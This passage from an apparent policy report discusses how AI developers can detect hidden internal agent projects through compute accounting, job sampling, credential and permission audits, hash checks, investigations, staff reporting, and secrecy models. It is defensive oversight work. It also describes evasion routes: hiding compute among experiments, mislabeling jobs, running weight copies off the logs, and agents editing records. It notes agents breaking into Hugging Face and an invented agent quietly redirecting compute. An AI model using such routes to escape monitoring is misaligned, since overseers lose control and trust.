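At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the gap amounts to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP:

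1.44 × 10^6 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the frontier AI laws in California and New York set their threshold at 10^26. A secret training run that used all of each month's gap would take about five months to reach the EU threshold and about four years to reach the state one.

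The same share of a larger fleet can do more computing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Two per cent of that fleet, at the same speed per chip, would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over eight days and 10^26 in less than three months. If a company keeps its unexplained share at 2% while its fleet grows, the amount of unexplained computing grows too, so the company should also set a limit in chip-hours.

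These figures are upper limits on the computing that hidden projects could have used. The 1.44 million chip-hours might have come from one secret training run, or from 20,000 crashed jobs that their owners never labelled. The 800-chip agent that fell far below California's training threshold would use only 0.8% of this fleet, so two such projects would fit within those unexplained chip-hours.

### Experiments are the hardest use to check

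Auditors can fairly easily check the final training runs that produce finished models, because a company does few of them and each is large and lasts for weeks. But these runs use a small share of a company's chips. Denain and Wu estimated that they accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, and a minority of that spending at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

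The table puts those estimates beside two spending breakdowns, Epoch AI's for OpenAI and Epoch AI's for the other three companies.

| Developer and period | Computing for research and development | Computing for serving users | Research share of the two | Final training runs as a share of research computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | No estimate |
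| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

The last column covers slightly different periods for the two Chinese companies. Their spending figures come from stock-market filings. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are less certain because they come from press reports of internal documents. All the figures measure money, and experiments get less work out of each dollar because researchers wait between runs and many jobs fail. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 OpenAI was dividing its computing about evenly between research and serving users.

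Anyone wanting to hide a project would probably put it among the experiments, because there are thousands of them, most are short, and many have names only the team understands. Published accounts won't help an overseer search the experiments. Sacra notes that Anthropic, for example, reports computing and infrastructure as a single expense, which came to $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and covers more than serving customers.

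The half of the fleet that serves users also needs checking, because a hidden agent could run through an ordinary customer account that is never billed. To rule this out, auditors can compare the amount of text the models processed with the amount the company billed for or knowingly gave away.

Total computing use can also stay level while the work it supports changes. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research on Astra, one of its most capable models, because of its possible hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers had openly and legitimately moved to other work, but a director who saw only the total would have noticed almost no change. The report also shows that a developer can break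 down its computing use weekly by type of model. A director might ask for the same breakdown by project, especially after the company has cancelled or paused one.

### Sampling the jobs that have a label

If a hidden project runs under the code number of a registered one, its chip-hours count as explained, so they don't appear in the unexplained share. To find false labels, the auditors have to open some of the labelled jobs and check whether the work matches the label.

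Suppose that 20 of the month's 10,000 jobs are falsely labelled and an auditor checks 200 jobs chosen at random. Each of the 20 has a 98% chance of being missing from the sample, so the chance that all are missing is about 0.98^20, or 67%, and the auditor has about a 33% chance of finding at least one. Checking 1,000 jobs raises this to 88% (1 − 0.9^20), and a 95% chance requires checking about 1,390.

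Repeating the audit every month makes it more likely to find a mislabelled job. If the project mislabels 20 jobs a month, an auditor who checks 200 a month has a 91% chance of sampling at least one of them within six months. But the auditor also has to recognise that the job is mislabelled. If the auditor has a 50% chance of missing each one, the chance of catching any in a single month falls from 33% to 18% for a sample of 200, and from 88% to 64% for a sample of 1,000.

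Auditors can do much better by drawing chip-hours at random instead of jobs, as financial auditors do when they sample by value. Suppose the 20 jobs are large and together use 2% of the chip-hours. Each draw then has a 2% chance of landing on one of them, and 200 draws have a 98% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^200). Small jobs are less likely to be picked this way, so part of the sample should still come from the list of jobs, with each job equally likely to be chosen.

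*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training, and that inspectors physically examine a random sample of chips. A developer could hide the logs of chips used in a secret run, but inspectors would eventually pick one of those chips. A simpler version would work inside a company. If a hidden job occupies 2,000 of 100,000 chips all month, an auditor who checks what 150 random chips are doing has a 95% chance of finding at least one running the job, whether or not the job appears in the scheduler's log.

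### Measurement error and false alarms

Some of the gap between the project list and computing use will always be error. In an experiment in *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), researchers took a company's own record of its AI use and a matching cloud bill, then planted discrepancies in the bill. These included unrecorded use of up to 8%, charges that slipped into the next billing period, rounding, and reserved capacity that sat 15% idle. After removing the effects of price changes, timing and idle capacity, their method estimated the unrecorded use to within 0.24 percentage points of the bill.

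That is impressively close, though on a fleet of 100,000 chips an error of 0.24 points is about 173,000 chip-hours a month, enough to keep 240 chips busy. The experiment also tested only the arithmetic, because nobody in it was disguising unrecorded use as something else. Its treatment of timing is still useful. Use that runs past the end of one month appears at the start of the next, so the error cancels out. A gap of similar size that recurs every month needs another explanation.

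Auditors can introduce errors by relying on manufacturers' specifications. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) compared projections based on these specifications with measured performance and found one that was 31% too low. A company with several kinds of chip should measure what each delivers before converting use of one kind into an equivalent amount of another, or keep a separate account for each.

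Jobs also legitimately use more computing than their descriptions suggest, in part because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP that really took 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest manager can use this as an excuse for booking extra time. If a registered training run has 10,000 chips for a month and its manager books 8% more time than it needs, the surplus is 576,000 chip-hours, which is exactly what the 800-chip agent requires and would leave an unexplained share of zero. To catch this, auditors have to compare each large project's use with what similar work has needed before.

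Software can help to sort the jobs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests using one classifier to tag the jobs that researchers submit to a cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents, though companies that divide up research differently may not get comparable results. Because few jobs are mislabelled, most of a classifier's alarms will be false. Suppose 20 of 10,000 jobs are mislabelled, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. Auditors would get 18 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, checking them all would take about 110 hours, less than a month's work for one person.

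The greater danger is that staff get used to explaining alarms away. An auditor who has heard "it was a failed test" 200 times is likely to accept it the next time. Requiring evidence that someone outside the team can check, such as the failed test's error log, helps reduce this risk.

### How misuse of computing has come to light

There is little evidence on how well these checks work against someone trying to hide a project. Most known cases of people misusing an institution's computers were discovered in other ways.

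In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with model training, as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern had damaged a research project of its commercial technology team but had not affected its large models. ByteDance also denied rumours that it had lost millions of dollars, but it later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), according to the South China Morning Post.

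According to the business publication People Matters, ByteDance alleges that the intern altered colleagues' models, inserted random delays and stopped their jobs, then sat in on the meetings where they tried to work out what was wrong. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing. ByteDance said it opened an internal review because training kept going wrong. The case is a poor guide to detecting secret projects because it involved sabotage of other people's work. A hidden agent that does its job quietly would cause no failures for colleagues to investigate.

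Cryptocurrency mining is a closer match, because miners want the computing power and do not want to disturb anyone. In 2018 Russian authorities arrested engineers at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov for trying to mine on its supercomputer. The machine had to stay offline, and security staff reportedly noticed when the engineers connected it to the internet. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported on a researcher who used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been testing the machines, an explanation that auditors would have accepted if they had checked only labels.

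The Sarov engineers were caught because of a network connection, and ByteDance's intern because of the damage the intern caused. An AI developer's staff would see neither sign if a hidden project's agent used the same approved tools and connections as other agents. These few cases can't show that compute accounting fails, because schemes that institutions stop early seldom become public, as is also true of corporate fraud.

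### Agents too small to stand out

Compute accounting works best against large projects, and an agent built from an approved model may use very little compute. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. By November the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Even if all of that money bought chip time at $2 an hour, $23,000 a day would buy 345,000 chip-hours a month, less than 0.5% of the 100,000-chip fleet's capacity. A hidden agent that used as much compute as the median researcher's agents would take up about 0.01%.

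No realistic improvement in measurement will pick the agent's computing use out of a 2% gap, and there may be no gap at all, because that use would appear under the model's ordinary internal service. Auditors have to look at who is using the model and what they have allowed it to access. The relevant records are the logs of internal model use, the credentials (the logins and keys that let a person or program call a model), and the permissions attached to those credentials.

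| Record | What to look for | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of model use | Heavy use by an account that belongs to no registered project | A copy of the model running outside the normal service |
| Credentials | Keys with no named owner, or one key that several programs share | An agent working through an employee's own login |
| Permissions | Access to training code, model weights or monitoring software that no register entry mentions | An agent that needs no special access |
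| Stored model files | A retrained variant that nobody has registered | A change made only in the agent's standing instructions |

The first, mechanical check is whether each key has an owner and a code number. Someone outside the project should cancel any key without them. If the key belongs to a hidden agent, whoever runs the agent then has to come forward or find another way to run it. Honest teams will sometimes lose access because of careless paperwork, so the company should give a few days' warning before canceling a key, unless the key opens training systems.

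Employees' own logins are harder to check. An account that calls a model for 20 hours a day used to suggest a program at work, but researchers now leave agents running overnight and often have four or more going at once. Normal use is also rising quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits trends to the company's figures, and at that rate an alert for doubled use would go off for the typical researcher every month. It makes more sense to compare people with colleagues doing similar work in the same month, and to look first at accounts that combine unusual use with powerful permissions, since far fewer people can change training code or copy model weights than use agents.

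The logs are incomplete too. OpenAI notes that its figures for coding agents cover "most, but not all" use, because its researchers' tools change so quickly. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not applied its safety monitoring to all the internal work in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a set capability level, and to any use of Astra with tools.

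OpenAI says that the software it uses to examine what a model is doing and investigate anything suspicious needs roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. An overseer looking for undeclared projects can begin with much less: the time, the account, the model, the tools and the amount of text. Starting there also protects staff, whose prompts may contain private matters, such as complaints about their managers.

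Someone with access to the weights can avoid the logs by running a copy of the model on a separate machine. One server with eight chips, running all month, uses 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.008% of the fleet's monthly total. The project would then leave a trace only in the chip count and the record of who copied the weights, so a company needs to check both.

An overseer can get some idea of an agent's purpose from its logs. For its September figures, OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. An overseer could apply the same method to a single account. If the register describes an agent as a software repair tool but most of its output is designs for new training experiments, the overseer can ask the team to explain the discrepancy.

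## Testing whether a project is what it is said to be

A project can be on the register, with all its chip-hours accounted for, and still be falsely described. A reviewer, such as an internal auditor, can check the description against traces, the records a team leaves whenever it needs data, permissions, tests, staff or money. Traces help because a team creates them to get what it needs, such as training access, whereas it writes its register entry knowing that overseers will read it.

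Asking whether a system is an agent won't tell a reviewer much, because Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of the term in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a model that directs its own process and use of tools. A program that uses a model to check every hour whether a training run looks healthy might be an agent by the first definition but not the second, because a programmer fixed the steps in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents more broadly, as any AI system with tools for taking actions. A team can therefore call its system a tool without lying, so the reviewer has to ask what the system does and for how long.

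### Which traces separate a tool from an agent

| Trace | Fits a narrow tool | Fits an autonomous agent | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and practice environments | Short examples with one good answer | Simulated jobs in which the model plans, uses tools and recovers from mistakes | Teams buy standard packages and use only part of them |
| Tools and credentials | Can read the file in front of it | Can run any code, start jobs or send messages | Administrators often grant permissions in bundles |
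| Unattended runs | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days | Time spent waiting counts as running |
| Internal tests ordered | Speed, and how often people accept its suggestions | Long tasks, research tasks, evading monitors | Safety staff may run the same tests on every model |
| Hiring and spending | Product engineers and low running costs | People who write practice tasks, and many experiments | Teams share staff and budgets |

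Practice environments are simulated tasks in which a model acts, receives a score and learns from it. They are probably the best evidence of a project's purpose, because somebody has to write a scoring rule that defines what the team counts as success. If the register describes a customer-service assistant but the model earns points for making another model train faster, the description is wrong or badly out of date.

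Many projects leave no training trace because they build software around a general model that the company already has. The same weights can finish a line of code or run experiments all weekend, so the reviewer has to read the orchestration code, which passes the model's output to tools and feeds back the results. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to score this code without running the agent. The score is based on what actions the system can take, where it operates, whether its developer fixed the order of steps, how often it consults a person and how much of its work a person can see.

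Three researchers scored ten open-source applications this way. Their overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was only 0.30 on what actions a system can take, which an overseer particularly needs to know. One difficulty is that developers add their own tools to the standard framework. Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest autonomy score for how rarely they consulted a person, so a reviewer who treated either feature as suspicious would have flagged most of them.

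A reviewer can learn more from records of the tools an agent has used than from a list of the tools it could use, but the records can still mislead. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. In some of the riskiest, agents were building ways to steal credentials and disguising them as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes that many of these were safety tests, and it couldn't tell whether apparent financial trades were real. A reviewer inside the company running the agent can usually find out whether a credential gave access to a live system or a test copy.

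The length of unattended runs is easy to measure but can easily be misinterpreted. In interactive use, Anthropic's coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, and in early January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A limit based on those figures would now flag many ordinary researchers, who leave agents running overnight. Anthropic calls duration "an imperfect proxy for autonomy", since a better model can do the same work in less time. A better measure would be the number of actions an agent takes between human decisions, not counting automatic approvals set up by the user as decisions.

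The tests a team orders show what it hopes or fears its model can do. Charnock and colleagues name two public tests as especially relevant to automating AI research: RE-Bench, which covers research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which covers software engineering. A team working only on code completion has little reason to keep running RE-Bench. The reviewer should find out who ordered the test, because safety staff may have done so to check for a capability they fear.

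Hiring and spending are vaguer evidence, but the personnel and finance departments keep records of both. A job opening for a machine-learning engineer could fit almost any project, while a purchase order for 500 simulated research tasks needs an explanation.

### When the purpose changes gradually

A project's description can become false without anyone deciding to change the project. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Experienced customers interrupted the agent more often than new ones did, so they were still watching it. But a register entry written in August that described human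 intervention as frequent would have been less accurate by December.

The tasks that teams give agents also change over time. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code, according to the company's September report. By August they used agents more for everything, and their use for technical help and for monitoring training runs had grown notably. A team whose "coding assistant" now monitors its training runs may just have changed its habits along with everyone else. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output, so an agent that mostly chose its own research directions would stand out.

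Changes this gradual are easiest to see by comparing the project with its last signed register entry. If an agent's unattended runs grow by 10% a month, an alert for a 25% rise on the previous month never goes off, even though the runs are about three times as long after a year (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). An alert for a 25% rise on the register entry would go off in the third month.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A reviewer's approval of a project's description could likewise lapse when the project changes in a way that requires a new register entry. If a project changes gradually, misreporting begins when someone confirms its register entry despite knowing it is out of date.

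### Whether the reviewed model is the one in use

A reviewer may examine one system while the project runs another, even if nobody intends to deceive. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days, but the model kept the same name throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, cite this episode to argue that a safety finding is useful only if later readers can tell which system it was about.

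They also measured how much the configuration behind a fixed model name changes. Over two months they sent OpenAI the same request under six model names, 11,600 times each, and recorded the code OpenAI attaches to each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. The most stable name returned 37 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of the answers under any name. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, and much of the variation may come from routine changes to hardware and serving software. A reviewer who flagged every change would face constant alarms, so it is more practical to check the agent's weights, standing instructions, tools and permissions, which determine what it can do.

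Hashes make it easy to check whether the running system uses the files that were reviewed. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different hash. The reviewer records the hashes during the review. Later, at a time the project team doesn't choose, the infrastructure team computes them again from the running system. If the project team did this itself, it could supply the hashes of the reviewed files while running different ones.

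*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a stronger check in which a sealed part of the processor computes the model's hash, ties it to the audit result and blocks any model whose hash doesn't match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of check was one to four years away.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the same. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, it doesn't show how the file was produced. To learn what a team trained the model to do, the reviewer needs a record of the training. With *AIBoMGen* (2026), the platform that runs the training, rather than the engineers, records and signs which data and settings went into a model. The published version handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, which are much simpler than training a large language model.

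A reviewer who can't access the files can still get some evidence from the model's behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a method that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. Such methods are better at distinguishing different models than at detecting a small change in one, and a team that knows the questions can train its model to give the expected answers.

### A "code completion tool"

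In this invented case, the register lists a tool that suggests the next few lines of code as an engineer types. According to the entry, it runs for seconds at a time and can read code but not change it. The September logs record 31 unattended runs of more than eight hours. Since June the project's credential has allowed it to start training jobs, and it has started 212.

Neither fact fits the description, but one innocent explanation could account for both. The team has to retrain its completion model from time to time, and may use an ordinary coding agent to look after the training. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers have used its coding agent Codex this way, and Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents now succeed at 79% of such training-run checks. An agent that watches a training run overnight is unattended for hours, and needs permission to start jobs so that it can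 restart one that crashes. If that is all that happened, the team should have registered the agent separately, and adding a second entry would fix the problem.

If this explanation is right, the jobs should train only the completion model, with settings an engineer chose. The agent should spend most of the night waiting, so 30 actions in ten hours would be plausible but 5,000 would not. Engineers elsewhere in the company should also be getting suggestions from the tool, which the reviewer can check by asking a few of them.

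The explanation is mostly right, but the project also contains a research agent. The code completion tool has 900 daily users, and 190 of the 212 jobs retrained its model. The other 22 trained a larger model, with settings that the agent chose and varied itself, and used 70% of the project's chip-hours. A reviewer who opened five jobs at random would have had a nearly 60% chance of seeing only retraining jobs.

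The project lead replies that an engineer tried the idea in July, and that it worked and grew from there. That may be true, but in late September, when most of the project's computing was already going to the research agent, the lead confirmed in writing that nothing in the entry had changed. Either the lead didn't know where the computing was going or lied, and the logs can't show which.

### How much one flag is worth

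As with alarms about mislabelled computing jobs, most flags will be wrong. Suppose 2 of a company's 400 registered projects have false descriptions, and a check flags 80% of such projects but also 5% of honest ones. On average, it produces 1.6 correct flags (2 × 0.8) and 19.9 wrong ones (398 × 0.05), so about 7% of its flags are right.

Now suppose that a second, independent check has the same error rates. On average 1.28 of the falsely described projects and about one honest project will fail both checks, so a project that fails both has about a 56% chance of being falsely described. The calculation is simplest in odds:

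odds after two checks = (2 ÷ 398) × (0.80 ÷ 0.05) × (0.80 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.29

Each failed check multiplies the odds that a project's description is false by 16. After two failed checks, the odds are 1.29 to 1, a probability of 56%, which is enough to justify an inquiry but not to dismiss anyone. Requiring two failed checks also lowers the share of false descriptions the company catches from 80% to 64%.

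The number of flags is weak evidence of whether any descriptions are false. If all 400 were true, the first check would still produce an average of 20 flags, only 1.5 fewer than if two were false. Chance alone typically moves the total by about four in either direction.

In practice a second check seldom multiplies the odds by close to 16, because the two checks are seldom independent. In the code completion case, any team that uses an agent to look after its training will have both long runs and permission to start training jobs, so the second warning adds little to the first. If half of the honest projects that fail the first check also fail the second, the second check multiplies the odds by only 1.6 (0.80 ÷ 0.50). Failing the second check then raises the chance that a project is falsely described from 7% to 11%.

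Two checks can also overlap because they rely on the same log or witness. Most of Ilya Sutskever's evidence against Sam Altman, for example, came from one witness. A reviewer who knows about the first flag may read the next record more suspiciously. Concealment can defeat several checks together, since a manager who disguises an agent's runs will probably disguise its tests too.

A good second check is one that an honest project would be no more likely to fail after failing the first. If a project has been flagged for long runs, checking whether anyone uses the supposed product is more informative than checking the computing budget, because long runs use a lot of computing even in an honest project. Ideally, a different person does the second check without knowing the result of the first.

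These error rates are invented, and no AI developer appears to have published real ones. A company could estimate its own by adding a few dummy projects with false descriptions to the register, along with matching records, and seeing how many its reviewers catch. It could estimate the rate of false alarms by checking projects whose purpose the auditors already know well.

### When a mismatch stands

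If the team can't explain the mismatch, the company has to find out who knew what. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Internal Investigations of Organizations* (2025) reproduces guidance that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2023 for organisations of every kind. Most of its advice would suit an AI developer, but some would be hard to apply. For example, it suggests that an organisation might ban employees under investigation from resigning, which many employers could not enforce.

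Under the guidance, investigators first assess whether the allegation is serious, credible and specific enough to pursue, and record the result. In the code completion case, the 22 training jobs and the signed confirmation make the allegation specific enough.

The company should preserve the records before anyone on the project learns of the inquiry. The guidance allows investigators to copy an employee's work computer over the network without the employee's knowledge, though local law may forbid this. It also advises them to check whether any important witness is about to leave. At an AI developer, the evidence includes scheduler logs, the agent's transcripts and standing instructions, and old versions of the model. The company has to switch off any automatic deletion of these records. The agent may be able to edit them, so administrators should remove its access.

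**Investigators should be independent.** Under the guidance, if managers have a conflict of interest, the next level up appoints the investigators, who may come from outside the organisation. The chief auditor could therefore run an inquiry into a project lead, but if the chief executive might be involved, directors with no part in the matter should appoint the investigators and receive their report. An outside firm is not necessarily independent, since the company under investigation may choose and pay it, as Cruise did. The team needs someone who can read training logs but doesn't work in the project's department. The guidance also lists a management representative as a possible team member, which would be risky when management may be hiding the project.

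Investigators should interview staff separately and in quick succession, so that people have little time to compare questions and answers. A sensible first interviewee is someone outside the team, such as the administrator who granted the training permission. Investigators can then ask team members what the tool does before showing them any logs. The guidance recommends having a second interviewer or a note-taker, and asking each person to confirm that the record is accurate. Investigators should not promise anonymity, and should explain that they represent the company, not the interviewee.

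The guidance treats an investigation as neutral fact-finding, with no presumption of guilt. People under suspicion must hear the specific allegations and be able to respond before the company disciplines anyone. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to be able to correct factual errors in an outside audit without influencing its conclusions. In the code completion case, the lead might have emailed the safety team about the research agent in August and assumed they would update the register. Investigators would find that email only if they looked for evidence in the lead's favour as well as evidence against the lead.

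**The findings should be in writing.** The Bureau of Indian Standards' text calls for a written report that explains the relevant facts and any limits on the investigation, whereas WilmerHale gave its findings on Altman orally. Lawyers may be reluctant to write a report that opponents could demand in court, but the guidance recommends taking legal advice on how to keep it confidential. The report should make clear whether the project's description was accurate, out of date through neglect, or knowingly false. Neglect may require only a corrected entry and closer checks, but a deliberate falsehood is concealment and may justify dismissal.

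The company should decide separately whether to pause the agent and whether to suspend the people involved. Pausing an agent sets an honest team back a few days, so it doesn't require much evidence. If the agent could do serious harm, engineers should pause it as soon as investigators have copied the records, or sooner if the danger is immediate. They shouldn't delete anything, because the agent's files are evidence. Suspending a person before the findings are ready can look like a verdict, and it may be enough to remove their access to the project and its records.

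The company should tell the relevant board committee when the inquiry opens. It should tell safety staff what the agent can do as soon as investigators have established it, because their earlier tests may have covered a different system. The guidance advises companies to consider reporting themselves to the authorities, with legal advice, partly because this can reduce their liability. If the law requires a report, the deadline may fall before the investigators finish, so lawyers should check for one on the first day. The company should also reconsider every approval that relied on the false description, and re-examine the other projects that the same person signed for.

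## Getting reports from staff

An overseer can use registers and logs to spot inconsistencies in a project, but people who work on it or alongside it can explain what the project is. In other industries, employees have exposed more wrongdoing than auditors have.

### Who finds corporate wrongdoing

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55).

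Customers supplied 21% of the tips and vendors 11%. An agent used only inside its developer has no customers to complain about it, but the developer has vendors, such as cloud providers and firms that write training tasks. The developer should let these vendors use its reporting channel too.

Tips tend to arrive late. The frauds they exposed had typically lasted 12 months, compared with six months for frauds that surveillance or monitoring caught. Reports from staff therefore supplement checks on computing and permissions but do not replace them.

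ACFE studies people who enrich themselves at their employer's expense, whereas executives who hide an agent may believe they are helping the company. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* is a closer comparison because it covers companies accused of deceiving their shareholders. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, removed smaller companies and weak cases, and kept 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. They read around 800 news articles about each one to find out who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each accounted for 13%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

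The true figure for employees may be higher, because the economists credited the journalist if an employee's tip stayed secret. They also gave credit to whoever started the exposure, so for Enron they chose the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

Both studies cover only frauds that somebody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. After the Enron scandal, all of them needed a new auditor, and journalists and investors examined them much more closely. The economists counted frauds that had begun before the scandal, when companies had no chance to behave better in anticipation of this scrutiny.

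Suppose that 3 in every 100 former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, against 1 in 100 other companies. If both groups were equally dishonest and the extra scrutiny caught everything, normal scrutiny detected only a third of frauds. If the extra scrutiny missed some, the share was lower. The economists' best estimate was about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The main weakness is the assumption that both groups were equally dishonest. The economists cite earlier research that found Andersen no less rigorous than other auditors, but if its clients were worse than average, normal scrutiny detects more than a third.

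Outside auditors check large listed companies, and so do investors who profit from finding bad news. Nobody outside an AI developer makes similar checks on its undeclared internal agents, so the share of these projects that are discovered could easily be below a third.

### Secrecy and the number of witnesses

Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who could report a project. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security against corporate espionage, partly through a practice called "information tenting". Staff working on a model code-named Strawberry had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in shared parts of the office.

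Limiting knowledge of a project to selected staff is a reasonable way to protect a trade secret, but it also gets employees used to not asking about their colleagues' work. Someone outside the project who notices an odd training run will probably assume that somebody senior has approved it.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how the number of people who know a secret affects its chance of coming out. He built it to test theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. The formula is:

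L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the probability that the secret has come out after t years. N is the number of people who know it, and p is the probability that each of them exposes it in a given year. The chance that all N people stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one exposes the secret is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The exponential turns this yearly figure into a probability over t years.

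Suppose each person who knows about a hidden agent project has a 1% chance of exposing it each year. After two years, a project known to 20 people has about a 31% chance of having been exposed, and one known to 200 people has about an 82% chance.

The 1% is an assumption. Grimes estimated far lower values from three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, which gave minimum values for p of about 4.1 in a million for PRISM, 4.2 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. The table uses the lowest and highest of these alongside the assumed 1%.

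| Chance that one person exposes the project in a year | 3 people know | 20 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% (assumed) | 6% | 31% | 82% |

*Chance that the project has come out after two years.*

The results depend almost entirely on p, and the three scandals are a poor guide to it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three were exposed, that they have little in common, and that Grimes counted whole institutions as conspirators. For PRISM, Grimes used the agency's entire staff of 30,000, although far fewer people would have known about the programme. He did this deliberately to get a minimum for p, but it makes a large difference. The discredited hair analysis was the specialism of 28 FBI agents, and using 28 instead of 500 in his calculation raises p to about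 0.4% a year. The assumed 1% is therefore less extreme than it looks in the table, though one scandal is hardly enough to establish it.

Hagen also questions whether a leak is enough. People may tell only a spouse or a friend, and outsiders often dismiss a rumour or a confession. A secret also doesn't have to last forever, since many schemes succeed before anyone exposes them. An executive who needed an undeclared agent for only six months might not mind if the board heard about it after two years.

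The published model also contained an error, which a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. When people died or left, the formula could make the probability of exposure fall over time, even though an exposed secret stays exposed. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as the number of people changes. If 20 people know about a project in its first year and 200 in its second, the corrected formula gives about a 65% probability of exposure. The original gives 82% because it applies the final number to both years.

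Even the corrected formula underestimates the chance of a leak from a large group. It treats the probability of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks per year, so that average can never exceed 1. The probability of a leak within two years therefore can't exceed about 86%, however many people know. If 200 people each independently have a 1% chance of talking every year, the two-year probability is actually 98% (1 − 0.99^400). For 20 people the error is small, with the formula giving 31% instead of 33%.

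Staff don't decide independently, either. They may all stay quiet because they trust the same leader, or several may come forward once one has. The model is most useful for comparing situations. An overseer usually can't choose how many people know about a hidden project, but can make each of them more willing to report it. If a good channel raised p from 1% to 3%, the chance of hearing about the 20-person project within two years would rise from 31% to 60%.

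### When agents replace colleagues

Agents could reduce the number of human witnesses more than any security policy could. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry, as Stix and colleagues do, that AI could replace the soldiers, civil servants and other helpers who might refuse to take part in a coup. They think the people most likely to attempt one are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

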